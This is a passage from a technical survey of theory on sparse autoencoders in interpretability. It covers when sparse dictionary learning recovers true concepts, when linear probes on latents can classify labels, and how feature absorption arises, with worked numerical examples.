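*A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) studies this problem for SAEs and related methods. It approximates the loss by treating each concept as if it appeared alone. This approximate loss is zero exactly when the SAE reconstructs each of the $n$ concept directions. With more latents than concepts, many solutions satisfy these $n$ conditions, and the paper gives one for four concepts in which every learned direction is wrong.

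Their approximation is accurate only for extremely sparse data. If each concept is active with probability at most $q$, and $C$ is the largest squared error on any input, the approximate loss differs from the true loss by at most $n^2Cq^2$. At $q = 1/n$ this bound equals $C$, so it is uninformative unless most inputs have no active concept. The compass example does not depend on the approximation, because its reconstruction is exact.

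Tang and colleagues also show that training can stop at a bad solution when a better one exists. Suppose two perpendicular concepts of strength 1 both activate the first latent, whose atom points halfway between them with coordinates (½, ½), while the second latent never fires. The reconstruction error is ½ for each concept. Yet no small change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone reduces the total error, so gradient descent stays there. They prove that such traps are common. Each way of dividing the concepts among latents has its own trap, provided that some latent gets several concepts and an encoder can produce the division.

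### Extreme sparsity

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the concepts' actual strengths. Their SAE uses the same weights for encoding and decoding, with no offsets and no L1 penalty. Each concept is off with probability $S$, independently of the others.

Even with the correct directions, this SAE gives the wrong strengths for concepts that interfere. If two concepts point in opposite directions and have strengths 1.0 and 0.8, the latents output 0.2 and 0, which the paper calls feature shrinking. If three concepts point at 120 degrees to each other and have strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the latents output 0.3, 0 and 0, which is called feature vanishing.

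The problem disappears as $S$ approaches 1, if no two directions have a positive inner product. In this limit, almost every input has at most one active concept, and ReLU removes the interference. Cui and colleagues prove that the true directions then minimise the loss, so an SAE that learns them recovers the concepts fully.

They also state that this solution is unique when there are as many latents as concepts. The compass example contradicts this claim for ReLU latents. It has four concepts, four latents, no positive inner products and one active concept at a time, yet both the true and the diagonal directions give zero error. With TopK and $k = 1$, the diagonal solution is no longer optimal.

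Cui and colleagues' Theorem 1 is also too broad, for the same reason. They claim that the true directions are optimal at any level of sparsity if they form opposite pairs or polygons and there are at least as many latents as concepts. Suppose two of the three concepts at 120 degrees are on with strength 1. An SAE with the true directions then outputs only half the activation, while four ReLU latents along the positive and negative axes of the plane reconstruct it exactly.

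The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can have pairwise non-positive inner products. Under this condition, a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold at most 8,192 concepts, whereas the largest SAE of Gao and colleagues had 16 million latents.

Shrinking harms classification less than it harms estimates of concept strength. Suppose two opposite concepts each appear independently in 5% of inputs, with strengths drawn from the same continuous distribution. The first latent fires whenever the first concept is stronger than the second. It has no false positives and misses 2.5% of the first concept's appearances, so its F1 is about 0.99.

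### Limits on how often concepts occur together

Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, allow several concepts per input but restrict how often any two of them appear together. They do not assume that anyone knows the number of concepts $n$. Their conditions on the codes are:

- H1: each input has at most $s$ active concepts, and $s$ stays fixed as $n$ grows.
- H2: when a concept is present, its average strength is not close to zero.
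- H3: among the inputs that contain one concept, the share that also contain any particular other concept is far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.

The concept directions must also be nearly perpendicular. Chen and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the directions are identifiable up to small errors and splitting. Any other dictionary that fits the data exactly and meets the same conditions contains either the true directions or groups of atoms that combine to give them. A class could therefore be spread over several atoms, so the theorem does not guarantee that a single latent will match it.

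H3 excludes common concepts. If a concept is independent of the others, the share of tennis texts that contain it equals its overall frequency. With a million concepts, every concept would have to appear in far fewer than one text in a thousand, so a concept such as "the text is in English" would violate H3.

The paper also has a guarantee for a training algorithm, which the results on optimal solutions lack. The algorithm gives every latent a fixed negative offset, so that each one fires on a chosen fraction $p$ of inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that after a constant number of steps, every concept has a latent whose weights point almost exactly along its direction. This holds for random concept directions and requires that:

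- The firing fraction $p$ suits the concepts' frequency. If concepts appear with frequency $f$, then $p$ should be above $f$ and roughly below $\sqrt{f}$. For $f = 0.0001$, this means between 0.0001 and 0.01, with a tighter upper limit if the activation has few dimensions.
- The concepts have similar frequencies, and each is reasonably strong in some of its appearances.
- The SAE is wide enough. If each input has $s$ equally strong concepts, it needs about $n(1/p)^s$ latents. With $s = 3$ and $p = 0.01$, that is a million latents per concept.

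Their own experiments succeeded with only a few latents per concept. They attribute the difference to a simplification in the proof that makes each latent learn independently. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a concept, that concept no longer contributes to the reconstruction error, so learning it in other latents too would do little to reduce the error.

### Agreement between training runs

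Even when the true concepts are unknown, one can train two SAEs and compare them. Nelson and colleagues call an SAE nearly identifiable if independent runs give nearly the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and signs of the atoms.

They show that two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still assign different codes. In the umbrella example, both could learn the four spokes but use different pairs for the same activation. To exclude this, they require an approximate restricted isometry, but only on the sets of atoms obtained by taking any two inputs in the data and combining the atoms each one uses.

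The main theorem adds three assumptions. Every atom must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share, as in the argument about planes. The latents' values must vary enough, and the reconstruction error must be below $\epsilon$ on practically every input. Two SAEs that meet these conditions have similar dictionaries and codes, and the differences vanish as $\epsilon$ goes to zero. If the true concepts also met the conditions, with the same number of atoms and the same sparsity, they could take the place of the second SAE, and the theorem would then show that the first SAE had approximately recovered them. Otherwise, both SAEs could learn similar dictionaries that don't match the true concepts.

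Nelson and colleagues tested this on activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 4,096 atoms and 40 active latents. The overlap column gives the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either.

| SAE design | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active latents | Sparse-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 90.9% |
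| TopK with negative values allowed | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 90.6% |
| The same, with a penalty for poor isometry | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 90.7% |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 90.8% |

The design with the lowest error had the least agreement, but the theorem concerns errors close to zero, and all four designs have much larger errors. The five-step encoder gave nearly perfect agreement on artificial data, so Nelson and colleagues suspect that training is what limits agreement on real activations. The probe accuracies are almost equal, which suggests that disagreement about individual latents need not make it harder to identify classes from a few of them.

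### Theorem 1 of Peng, Kleinberg and Garg

Peng and colleagues study what happens when a dictionary has the wrong size. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, $x = Az$, with $M$ concepts in total and at most $K$ active per input. They also assume that $z$ is rich, meaning that every set of $K$ concepts occurs together, with strengths so varied that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains them all.

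Theorem 1 compares $A$ with any rival dictionary that reproduces every activation exactly and satisfies the same isometry condition. There are three possibilities:

- A rival cannot describe every input with fewer than $K$ atoms.
- A rival with $M$ atoms, at most $K$ of them active per input, is the true dictionary in a different order.
- A rival with fewer than $M$ atoms must use at least $2K$ of them on some input.

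Peng and colleagues illustrate the last case with a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might replace the two words with "sidewalktree". They would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", instead of one to describe a tree on its own.

The proof links each true atom to the rival atoms that reconstruct it. Any $2K$ or fewer true atoms are linearly independent, so together they link to at least as many rival atoms. If the rival used fewer than $2K$ atoms per input, any $K$ true atoms would link to fewer than $2K$ rival atoms in total. Peng and colleagues show from these two facts that each true atom can be matched to a different rival atom, so such a rival must have at least $M$ atoms.

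Another theorem covers larger cuts in dictionary size. For almost every choice of directions in 4,096 dimensions, a dictionary with 10% fewer atoms must use at least 411 of its atoms on some input, however small $K$ is.

The richness assumption is an idealisation. A million concepts form about $10^{442}$ different sets of 100, and many of those sets would make no sense in a text. Theorem 1 also requires exact reconstruction, which SAEs do not achieve.

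### Theorem 2 and the most common concepts

Theorem 2 drops both of these requirements. It concerns a dictionary with $m < M$ atoms, at most $K$ active per input, that satisfies the isometry condition and has a loss within a constant factor of the best possible. The data must be regular in three ways:

- Exactly $K$ concepts are on for each input.
- For every pair of concepts, when the first is on, the second is off with probability at least $\rho > 0$.
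- Given which concepts are on, their strengths lie between 0 and 1, and every combination of strengths has a probability density between two positive constants.

Let $p_i$ be the prevalence of concept $i$, meaning the fraction of inputs on which it is on. Sort the concepts from most to least prevalent, and let $T(m)$ be the total prevalence of all those after the $m$-th. For any cut-off $\eta$ below 1 there is a constant $C$, independent of $m$ and $M$, such that the SAE recovers every concept with

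$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

in both direction and activation, with $\eta$ as the cut-off for the inner product and for F1.

The tail limits the loss of the best dictionary. A dictionary with the $m$ most common concepts makes errors only on inputs that contain a rarer one, and those make up at most a fraction $T(m)$ of the data. An SAE with nearly the best loss must therefore have a loss of order $T(m)$ or less. If it handled concept $i$ badly, it would make errors on a fraction $p_i$ of inputs, and its loss would be too high when $p_i$ is much larger than $T(m)$.

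Suppose prevalence follows a power law with exponent 2, so that the $i$-th most common concept has prevalence $c/i^2$. The tail after $m$ then adds up to about $c/m$, and the condition for the $r$-th concept becomes

$$\frac{c}{r^2} \ge \frac{C c}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \sqrt{m/C}$$

With $m = 10{,}000$ and $C = 1$, the guarantee covers the 100 most common concepts. Covering ten times as many requires a dictionary 100 times as large. If $K$ is above 1, the power law cannot hold for the very most common concepts, because the prevalences must sum to $K$ and none can exceed 1. The calculation still works if the law holds from rank $r$ onwards.

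For a general exponent $\alpha$ above 1, the number of guaranteed concepts grows like $m^{1-1/\alpha}$. Again with $C = 1$ and $m = 10{,}000$, this number is about 580 for $\alpha = 3$ but only one for $\alpha = 1.2$. Word frequencies follow a power law with an exponent near 1. If concept frequencies do too, the theorem guarantees almost no concepts until the dictionary has nearly as many atoms as there are concepts.

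Setting $C$ to one is also very generous. One step of the proof applies only to sets of concepts that the SAE reconstructs with an average squared error below a threshold. That threshold is at most about $10^{-23}$ for $K = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, according to the formula in the paper's appendix. The proof would therefore give a $C$ at least of the order of $10^{23}$, and under the exponent-2 law even the most common concept would need a dictionary of about that size for the guarantee to apply. The theorem is best read as showing that, under its assumptions, prevalence relative to the tail is enough for recovery, not as predicting how many concepts a real SAE will find. Peng and colleagues say that the bound is probably loose, since their simulated SAEs recovered far more concepts than it guarantees.

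The authors proved restricted versions of the theorems in "Formal Conditions for Autoencoders to Learn Class-Relevant Features" themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions. They have published checks in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

The assumptions behind the main results compare as follows.

| Result | Concepts on together | Concept directions | Further conditions | What follows |
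|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues, extreme sparsity | Almost never more than one | No positive inner products | As many latents as concepts, or more | The true directions are an optimal solution |
| Chen and colleagues, training guarantee | At most $s$, and each pair rarely | Random | Wide SAE, suitable offset, similar frequencies | Training finds every direction |
| Nelson and colleagues, main theorem | Varied combinations | Approximate restricted isometry of the learned atoms | Tiny error on practically every input | Two runs nearly agree |
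| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 1 | At most $K$, in every combination | Lower restricted isometry | Exact reconstruction | No equally efficient rival exists |
| Peng and colleagues, Theorem 2 | Exactly $K$, with no inseparable pairs | Lower restricted isometry | Loss within a constant factor of the best | Recovery of the most common concepts |

### Tests across sizes and data sets

If larger SAEs recover a growing list of the most common concepts, atoms in a small SAE should reappear in every larger one. SAEs trained on different data should also share the atoms for concepts that are common in both datasets. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two text embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on embeddings of 90 million texts and counted two atoms as a match if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7.

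In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of atoms for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching latents by the correlation between their activations gave 59.7% and 66.4%. The test of the second prediction used SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five different selections of the data, including one with only Wikipedia-based sources and one without any. Pairs of these SAEs shared 26% to 59% of their atoms. Principal directions from the same selections matched at most 15% of the time, with a median of 1%.

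Chance cannot explain these matches, since random directions in thousands of dimensions have cosine similarities close to zero. But a cut-off of 0.7 is lenient, because an atom that blends a concept's direction equally with a perpendicular one would still match, with a cosine similarity of 0.71. Because $C$ is unknown, the theorem also does not predict a particular percentage of matches, so these results can hardly count against it. Atoms for more prevalent features were more likely to persist, though, which the theory does imply. These results all concern embeddings of whole texts, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing activations inside language models next.

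### From a recovered concept to a classifier

Suppose the label $y$ is 1 exactly when concept $i$ is on. Activation recovery means that some latent $h_j$ and threshold $\tau$ satisfy

$$F_1\big(\mathbf{1}\{z_i > 0\},\ \mathbf{1}\{h_j > \tau\}\big) > \eta$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Since $y$ equals $\mathbf{1}\{z_i > 0\}$, the rule "predict the class when $h_j$ is above $\tau$" is a classifier with an F1 above $\eta$ that uses a single latent. Its precision and recall are both above $\eta/(2-\eta)$, and its error rate is below $2p_i(1-\eta)/\eta$. For $\eta = 0.9$ and a concept that is on in 1% of inputs, precision and recall are above 0.81 and fewer than 0.23% of inputs are misclassified.

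The theorem shows that such a latent and threshold exist but does not identify them, so choosing them still requires labelled examples. The argument also does not apply to labels that combine several concepts.

The guarantee does not cover rare classes. Under the power law with exponent 2 and $C = 1$, it covers the 500th most common concept only if the SAE has at least 250,000 latents. The relevant frequency is the concept's frequency in the SAE's own training data, so a class that makes up half of a balanced benchmark may be far too rare in general web text to be covered. Training the SAE on texts in which the class is common could bring it within the guarantee.

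The guarantee also excludes concepts that always occur together, because they violate the second regularity condition. The condition also fails when only one concept implies the other, as when every text about dogs is also about animals. Peng and colleagues cover some of these cases in a separate theorem. If two concepts always occur together in the training data, a single latent that fires for both can classify either one perfectly on similar data. The error appears only on inputs that contain one concept without the other.

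## When a sparse code separates classes

Suppose an SAE is perfect, in that every concept has its own latent and the latent always equals the concept's strength. Whether one latent, a few latents or a linear probe can predict the label still depends on how the concepts determine the label.

### From concepts to labels

| Label | Example | Latents needed | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One concept | mentions tennis | 1 | a threshold |
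| Union of $r$ concepts | mentions any of $r$ racket sports | $r$ | a sum and a threshold |
| Weighted threshold | praise outweighs complaints | every latent with a non-zero weight | a linear probe |
| Exclusive-or of two concepts | is in French or is a question, but not both | 2 | a non-linear classifier |

A class that is a union of $r$ concepts is easy to separate because concept strengths are never negative, so the sum of the $r$ latents is above zero exactly when at least one of the concepts is on. Any one of these latents, used alone as a classifier, has perfect precision but misses examples that contain only the other concepts. If the concepts are equally common and never overlap, its F1 is $2/(r+1)$, which is 0.67 for two concepts and 0.18 for ten.

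A linear probe can't always detect a conjunction, such as "mentions tennis and is in French", from the latents for its two parts. If the latents are always 0 or 1, the probe can test whether their sum is above 1.5. But if their strengths vary, the positive code (0.1, 0.1) is a weighted average of three negative codes, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), so no linear probe classifies all four correctly. Setting every nonzero latent to 1 before fitting the probe solves this.

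A linear probe on all the latents can always compute a weighted threshold, but a probe on only a few of them may not be accurate. Suppose 100 concepts contribute equal, independent and roughly bell-shaped amounts to a score, and half the inputs are above the threshold. A probe on ten of the latents classifies about 60% of inputs correctly, and a probe on 50 about 75%.

A linear probe cannot compute the exclusive-or of two concepts, even when each concept has a perfect on/off latent. This is equivalent to predicting whether the two coordinates match in the four-point example, where a linear probe gets at most three of the four points right. Adding a third latent that fires only when both concepts are on would solve the problem, but an SAE that recovers only the true concepts has no such latent unless the pair is itself a concept. The problem may matter little in sparse data. If each concept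 is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, a probe that predicts a positive whenever at least one concept is on has an F1 of 0.997 for the exclusive-or.

### Linear in the concepts, non-linear in the activation

These results are about probes on the code. A probe on the activation can do just as well if the concept directions are linearly independent, because each concept's strength is then a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates. The directions can't be independent under superposition. Barin-Pacela and colleagues illustrate the problem using an example with three concepts in two dimensions and a label that is 1 when the first concept's strength is above 0.5.

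Put the three directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, so that $a_1 = (1, 0)$, $a_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ and $a_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$. Strengths run from 0 to 1, and at most two concepts are on at once. Now compare three inputs:

| Code | Label | Activation | $a_1 \cdot x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 1, 0) | 1 | (0.1, 0.87) | 0.1 |
| (0.6, 0, 1) | 1 | (0.1, −0.87) | 0.1 |
| (0.1, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.1, 0) | 0.1 |

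The negative activation lies halfway between the two positive ones. If both positive activations are on one side of a line, their midpoint is too, so no linear probe can classify all three correctly.

The sparse code recovers the separation. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount to all three strengths leaves the activation unchanged. Among the codes that produce a given activation, only one has no negative entries and at least one zero:

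$$z_i = \tfrac{2}{3}\Big(a_i \cdot x - \min_j a_j \cdot x\Big)$$

For the activation (0.1, 0.87), the three inner products are 0.1, 0.7 and −0.8, and the formula returns (0.6, 1, 0). A threshold of 0.5 on the first entry then labels every input correctly. The minimum makes this readout non-linear.

Larger dictionaries have no such simple formula, so people use iterative methods. Matching pursuit repeatedly picks the atom that best fits the part of the activation not yet explained. On (0.1, 0.87), it first gives the second atom a strength of 0.7, then gives the first atom 0.45. Next it adds 0.225 to the second and 0.1125 to the first, which brings the first to 0.56, past the threshold. The estimates converge to 0.6 for the first atom and 1 for the second. On (0.1, 0), it gives the first atom 0.1 and stops.

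An SAE encoder computes its latents in only one step. If its ReLU latents read along the true directions, the first latent is 0.1 for all three inputs. No choice of encoder weights lets a single latent separate the classes, because a threshold on one ReLU latent is still a straight line in the activation space. A linear classifier on all the latents also fails when they read along the true directions, because the positive code (0.51, 1, 0) produces latents of (0.01, 0.745, 0), which is a weighted average of the latents for the negative codes (0.5, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0).

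A probe on the activation can also have this fault, even if it makes no errors on the training data. Suppose those data contain the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The function $z_1 - z_3$ is linear in the activation, and on these data it is above 0.5 exactly when $z_1$ is. On the missing combination, a probe that uses this function misses three-quarters of the positives if strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. Barin-Pacela and colleagues use the same kind of held-out combination to test compositional generalisation.

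### How many dimensions a linear readout needs

Interference causes the problem in this example. A linear probe for one concept also responds to every other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to the probe, and these responses add up.

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are needed to keep the total under control for every combination of up to $k$ active concepts out of $M$. They prove that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond to at least $2k$ other concepts by more than $1/k$ each. At least half of those responses have the same sign. In the case that matters, turning on $k$ of those concepts together pushes the probe over its threshold although its own concept is off. This gives a lower bound of order

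$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{M}{k}$$

compared with $k \log(M/k)$ for non-linear recovery. For a million concepts with 100 active, Barin-Pacela and colleagues turn these into the figures of 20,000 and 920 dimensions by setting the unknown constants to one.

The main lower bound, which concerns estimating strengths between −1 and 1, does not cover that example. The theorem requires the permitted error to be above $\sqrt{5}\,k^{1.5}/\sqrt{M}$, which is 2.2 here, and always answering zero would give a smaller error. Shi and colleagues also describe the bound as applying when $k$ grows no faster than $\log M$, which is only about 14 when $M$ is a million. The version for classifying on/off concepts does apply, because it requires only $k < \sqrt{M}$.

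The upper bound shows how much the constants matter. Garg and colleagues use random directions with inner products below $0.5/k$, and their formula gives about 2.2 million dimensions in this example, which is more than it would take to give every concept its own dimension. The figure of 20,000 could therefore be far from the true requirement.

It is also a requirement for the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, fixes the set of active concepts and draws the directions at random. The chance that interference on a given concept exceeds $\varepsilon$ is then at most

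$$2\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\varepsilon^2}{2k}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Keeping all million concepts within 0.5 with 99% probability takes about 15,300 dimensions by this bound. But someone who wants to predict one class needs only one concept, and for that about 4,240 dimensions are enough.

In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and 100 active concepts, each with strength 1, the interference is roughly bell-shaped with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.16. If the million concepts are equally common, each is active in one input in 10,000. A threshold of 0.5 gives false positives on 0.07% of inputs, about seven for every true positive. Raising the threshold to 0.75 gives a precision of 99%, a recall of 95% and an F1 of 0.97. An ordinary linear probe can therefore work very well in a layer that is far too small for the worst-case guarantee.

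This calculation assumes that concepts are independent and have random directions, which may not be true of real concepts. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and may have similar directions. This similarity helps a probe on typical text but not on a text about Christmas in July. Non-linear recovery can help most with such unusual combinations.

Vompa treats ordinary ReLU and TopK encoders as linear readouts for this purpose. For a single ReLU latent, this follows from Garg and colleagues' corollary that adding an offset and an increasing activation function doesn't reduce the number of dimensions needed. The corollary considers each latent separately, though, while TopK compares latents with one another. A probe that combines several ReLU latents is a small two-layer network, a case Garg and colleagues leave to future work. *Toy Models of Superposition*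 argues more broadly that a linear map followed by one non-linearity is much more restricted than the algorithms used for sparse recovery. Vompa's proposal, IHT-SAE, adds steps in which the encoder compares its reconstruction with the activation, corrects the latents and keeps the $k$ largest.

### Classifying without decoding

Compressed learning skips recovery and trains the classifier on the compressed data. *Finding needles in compressed haystacks* (Calderbank and Jafarpour, 2009) shows that, with high probability, a linear support vector machine (SVM) trained this way is nearly as accurate as the best linear threshold classifier on the original sparse data. Here the original data are the concept strengths and the compressed data are the activations.

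The three-direction example seems to contradict this, but it breaks the conditions that make compressed learning work. If the concept directions $A$ satisfy restricted isometry with constant $\delta$ for codes with up to $2k$ non-zero entries, they also nearly preserve inner products between codes with up to $k$:

$$\big|(Az)\cdot(Az') - z\cdot z'\big| \le \delta\,\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert z'\rVert$$

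An SVM scores an input by a weighted sum of its inner products with training examples. When $\delta$ is small, the scores change little, so inputs whose scores were not close to the threshold keep their labels. In the three-direction example, the code (1, 1, 1) gives an activation of zero, so $\delta$ is at least 1. The classes also have no margin between them, because strengths just above and just below 0.5 have different labels.

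With this inequality, the number of dimensions that random directions need still grows with $k^2$, up to a logarithmic factor. To read one on/off concept, let $z'$ be the code in which only that concept is on. An input with 100 active concepts has a code of Euclidean length 10, so the error can reach $10\delta$. Keeping it below 0.5 requires $\delta < 0.05$. Random directions need on the order of $k\log(M/k)/\delta^2$ dimensions to reach a given $\delta$. With $\delta = 0.5/\sqrt{k}$, that becomes $4k^2\log(M/k)$, or about 370,000 dimensions in this example if the constant is one.

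Where compressed learning does apply, a linear probe on the activations is already nearly as good as the best linear probe on the true concepts, so an SAE has little room to improve accuracy. It could still reduce the number of latents that the classifier needs.

### Classes that occupy subspaces

Some classes are characterized by a low-dimensional subspace rather than by a concept or a short list of concepts. Photographs of one person's face under different lighting, for example, lie close to one such subspace, and another person's photographs lie close to a different one. In 2009, John Wright and colleagues proposed sparse representation classification for this kind of data. It uses the labelled training images as atoms, reconstructs a new image from them with an L1 penalty, and picks the class whose atoms reconstruct the image with the smallest error.

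The method depends on the new image's code using mostly atoms of its own class. *A geometric analysis of subspace clustering with outliers* (Soltanolkotabi and Candès, 2012) gives a geometric condition under which the code uses only those atoms. The paper studies sparse subspace clustering, a version without labels that rebuilds each data point from the other points using the smallest sum of absolute weights. It assumes that all points have length one and that each lies exactly on one of several unknown subspaces.

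The condition compares two quantities for each class:

- The inradius $r$ measures how well the class's points cover its subspace. Leave out the point to be rebuilt, take the smallest convex shape that contains the other points of the class and their negatives, and find the radius of the largest ball that fits inside it. Use the smallest such radius over all choices of the omitted point.
- The incoherence $\mu$ measures how close other classes come. It is the largest absolute cosine between a point of another class and one of this class's "dual directions".

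If $\mu < r$, every point in the class is rebuilt only from points of its own class.

The dual directions come from a second way to calculate the cost of a reconstruction. The lowest cost of rebuilding $x$ from its own class equals the largest possible value of $\lambda \cdot x$, where $\lambda$ is a vector in the class's subspace with $|\lambda \cdot p| \le 1$ for each of the class's other points $p$. The dual direction for $x$ is the direction of the best $\lambda$, whose length is at most $1/r$. For a point $p$ of another class, $|\lambda \cdot p|$ is therefore at most $\mu/r$, which is below 1. Now take any reconstruction $x = \sum_p w_p\,p$ that uses such a point. Then

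$$\lambda \cdot x = \sum_p w_p\,(\lambda \cdot p) < \sum_p |w_p|$$

The left side is the lowest objective value within the class and the right side is the objective value of the mixed reconstruction, so a reconstruction that uses another class always has a higher value.

The condition is much easier to meet when a class's points are well spread out. For a class that fills a plane, if the points available for rebuilding lie along two lines at right angles, $r$ is 0.71, and points of other classes must be more than 45 degrees from the dual directions. If the two lines are 10 degrees apart, $r$ falls to 0.09 and the required angle rises to 85 degrees. Soltanolkotabi and Candès prove that the method can succeed even when the classes' subspaces intersect. It also worked in simulations with ten subspaces of 7 to 10 dimensions in a 50-dimensional space, where the subspaces' dimensions add up to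 more than 50. Their theorems assume noiseless data, and *Robust subspace clustering* (Soltanolkotabi, Elhamifar and Candès, 2014) extends the approach to noisy data.

For an SAE, the equivalent would be a separate pool of atoms for each class. If the SAE reconstructed every input using only its own class's pool, the sum of a pool's latents would be positive only for inputs of that class, so the class label would be a union of those latents. A linear readout could then recover the label, but it might not be sparse because the pool could contain many latents.

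Separate pools are plausible for some labels, such as the programming language of a piece of code, but not for others. A French text about tennis and a French text about cooking both use the French atom, so "tennis" and "cooking" do not have separate pools. The tennis latent can still classify the texts, but the subspace theorem does not explain why.

### How many labelled examples the classifier needs

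Predictive sparse coding trains the dictionary and a linear classifier together, using labels. Mehta and Gray (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Predictive Sparse Coding*, bound how far the classifier's average loss on new data can exceed its loss on the training data. With $d$ dimensions, $p$ atoms and $N$ labelled examples, the main term is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{dp}{N}}$$

ignoring logarithms. With 4,096 dimensions and 16,384 atoms, this drops below 1 only after 67 million labelled examples.

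The bound also requires the codes to be stable when the dictionary changes slightly, a condition that earlier bounds for reconstruction did not require. Suppose two atoms are almost identical. A tiny change to either could shift all the activity from one latent to the other. The reconstruction would barely change, but the prediction could change completely if the classifier gives the two latents different weights.

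Mehta and Gray make two assumptions to ensure that a small change in the dictionary changes the code only slightly. The first is that any $s$ atoms are far from linearly dependent, where $s$ is the maximum number of active latents. The second is a margin $\tau$ between the atoms in use and nearly all the others. Their encoder finds the code that minimizes squared error plus an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$. In their scaling, it leaves an atom unused when the atom's inner product with the reconstruction error is below $\lambda$. The margin assumption requires this inner product to be at least $\tau$ below $\lambda$ for all but $s$ of the atoms. If the dictionary then changes by at most $\tau^2\lambda/43$, those atoms remain unused and the code changes only slightly.

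These requirements are strict. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\tau = 0.05$, the dictionary can change by only about 0.000006, and the bound requires at least 1.5 million labelled examples. However, Mehta and Gray report evidence that useful margins occur on real data if the analysis allows for slightly more active atoms than the codes use.

An SAE followed by a probe needs far fewer labels because the dictionary is already fixed. Suppose someone wants to find the best single latent out of 16,384, with firing thresholds chosen in advance. Each latent can count for or against the class, which makes 32,768 possible rules. By a standard bound (Hoeffding's inequality applied to all the rules at once), with 95% probability every rule's measured accuracy is within

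$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2 \times 32{,}768 / 0.05)}{2N}}$$

of its true accuracy. That is about 8 percentage points for 1,000 labelled examples and under 3 for 10,000. So if a latent that matches the class exists, a modest labelled set is enough to find one that is nearly as accurate. For a rare class the set would need to be larger or balanced, since accuracy says little when almost every example is negative.

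### Which assumptions SAEs meet

| Assumption | Where it matters | Do SAEs meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Few active latents | Everywhere | Yes, by design |
| No negative latents | Unions | Yes with ReLU |
| The encoder finds the best sparse code | Non-linear recovery, subspace classes, predictive sparse coding | Not in general, because it has only one step |
| Small sets of atoms are far from linearly dependent | Non-linear recovery, predictive sparse coding | Standard training does not enforce it |
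| A gap between used and unused atoms | Predictive sparse coding | No guarantee |
| Separate atoms for each class | Subspace classes | Depends on the labels |

The effect of having no gap is easiest to see with TopK. If the 40th largest latent is 0.300 and the 41st is 0.299, an encoder that keeps 40 sets the smaller one to zero. A slight change in the activation can reverse their order, so one latent drops from about 0.3 to 0 and the other jumps from 0 to about 0.3. A probe that uses only one of the two could change its prediction. Under an L1 penalty, the best code usually changes more gradually, because a latent shrinks towards zero before it reaches it.

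Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with an iterative method, while keeping its dictionary, removes the one-step restriction, but the method is still limited to the atoms the SAE learned. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried this on synthetic data, it did not meaningfully improve recovery, because many of those atoms pointed in the wrong directions.

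## How sparse reconstruction merges, splits and absorbs class features

An SAE with the lowest possible loss may have no latent that matches a class, even when the class is a single concept with its own direction. One latent may merge several concepts, or several narrow latents may split a broad concept. A narrow latent may also absorb some of a broad latent's cases, so that the broad latent does not fire on them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues described absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024). Dorrell gives the example of a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short".

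### The arithmetic of absorption

Suppose the class is "mentions dogs", with direction $a$, and 40% of dog texts also mention labradors, with direction $b$. The two directions are perpendicular and have length one, and each concept has strength 1 when it is on. A labrador text then has the activation $a + b$, and an SAE can code it in two ways:

- With separate atoms $a$ and $b$, both latents equal 1, so their sum is 2.
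- With a merged atom $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, a single latent equals $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41.

Both codes reproduce the activation exactly, but the code with the merged atom has a lower L1 penalty. Dog texts without labradors still use the atom $a$. Across all dog texts, merging lowers the average sum of the latents from 1.4 to 1.17.

Merging also improves reconstruction. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best value for each active latent is $\lambda/2$ below its exact value. The merged code has one active latent instead of two, so the squared error on a labrador text falls from $\lambda^2/2$ to $\lambda^2/4$.

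The dog latent now fires on only 60% of dog texts, so its recall is 0.6. Its precision is still 1, which gives an F1 of $2 \times 0.6/1.6 = 0.75$. If a fraction $q$ of the class carries the child concept, F1 falls to $2(1-q)/(2-q)$, which is 0.33 when $q$ is 0.8.

A probe that adds the dog latent and the merged latent still classifies every text correctly. After absorption, therefore, no single latent matches the class, but a sparse probe can still detect it, although a class with ten absorbed breeds would need eleven latents. Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which the leftover latent stands for "a dog of none of the listed breeds".

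### Why no optimal latent fires only alongside another

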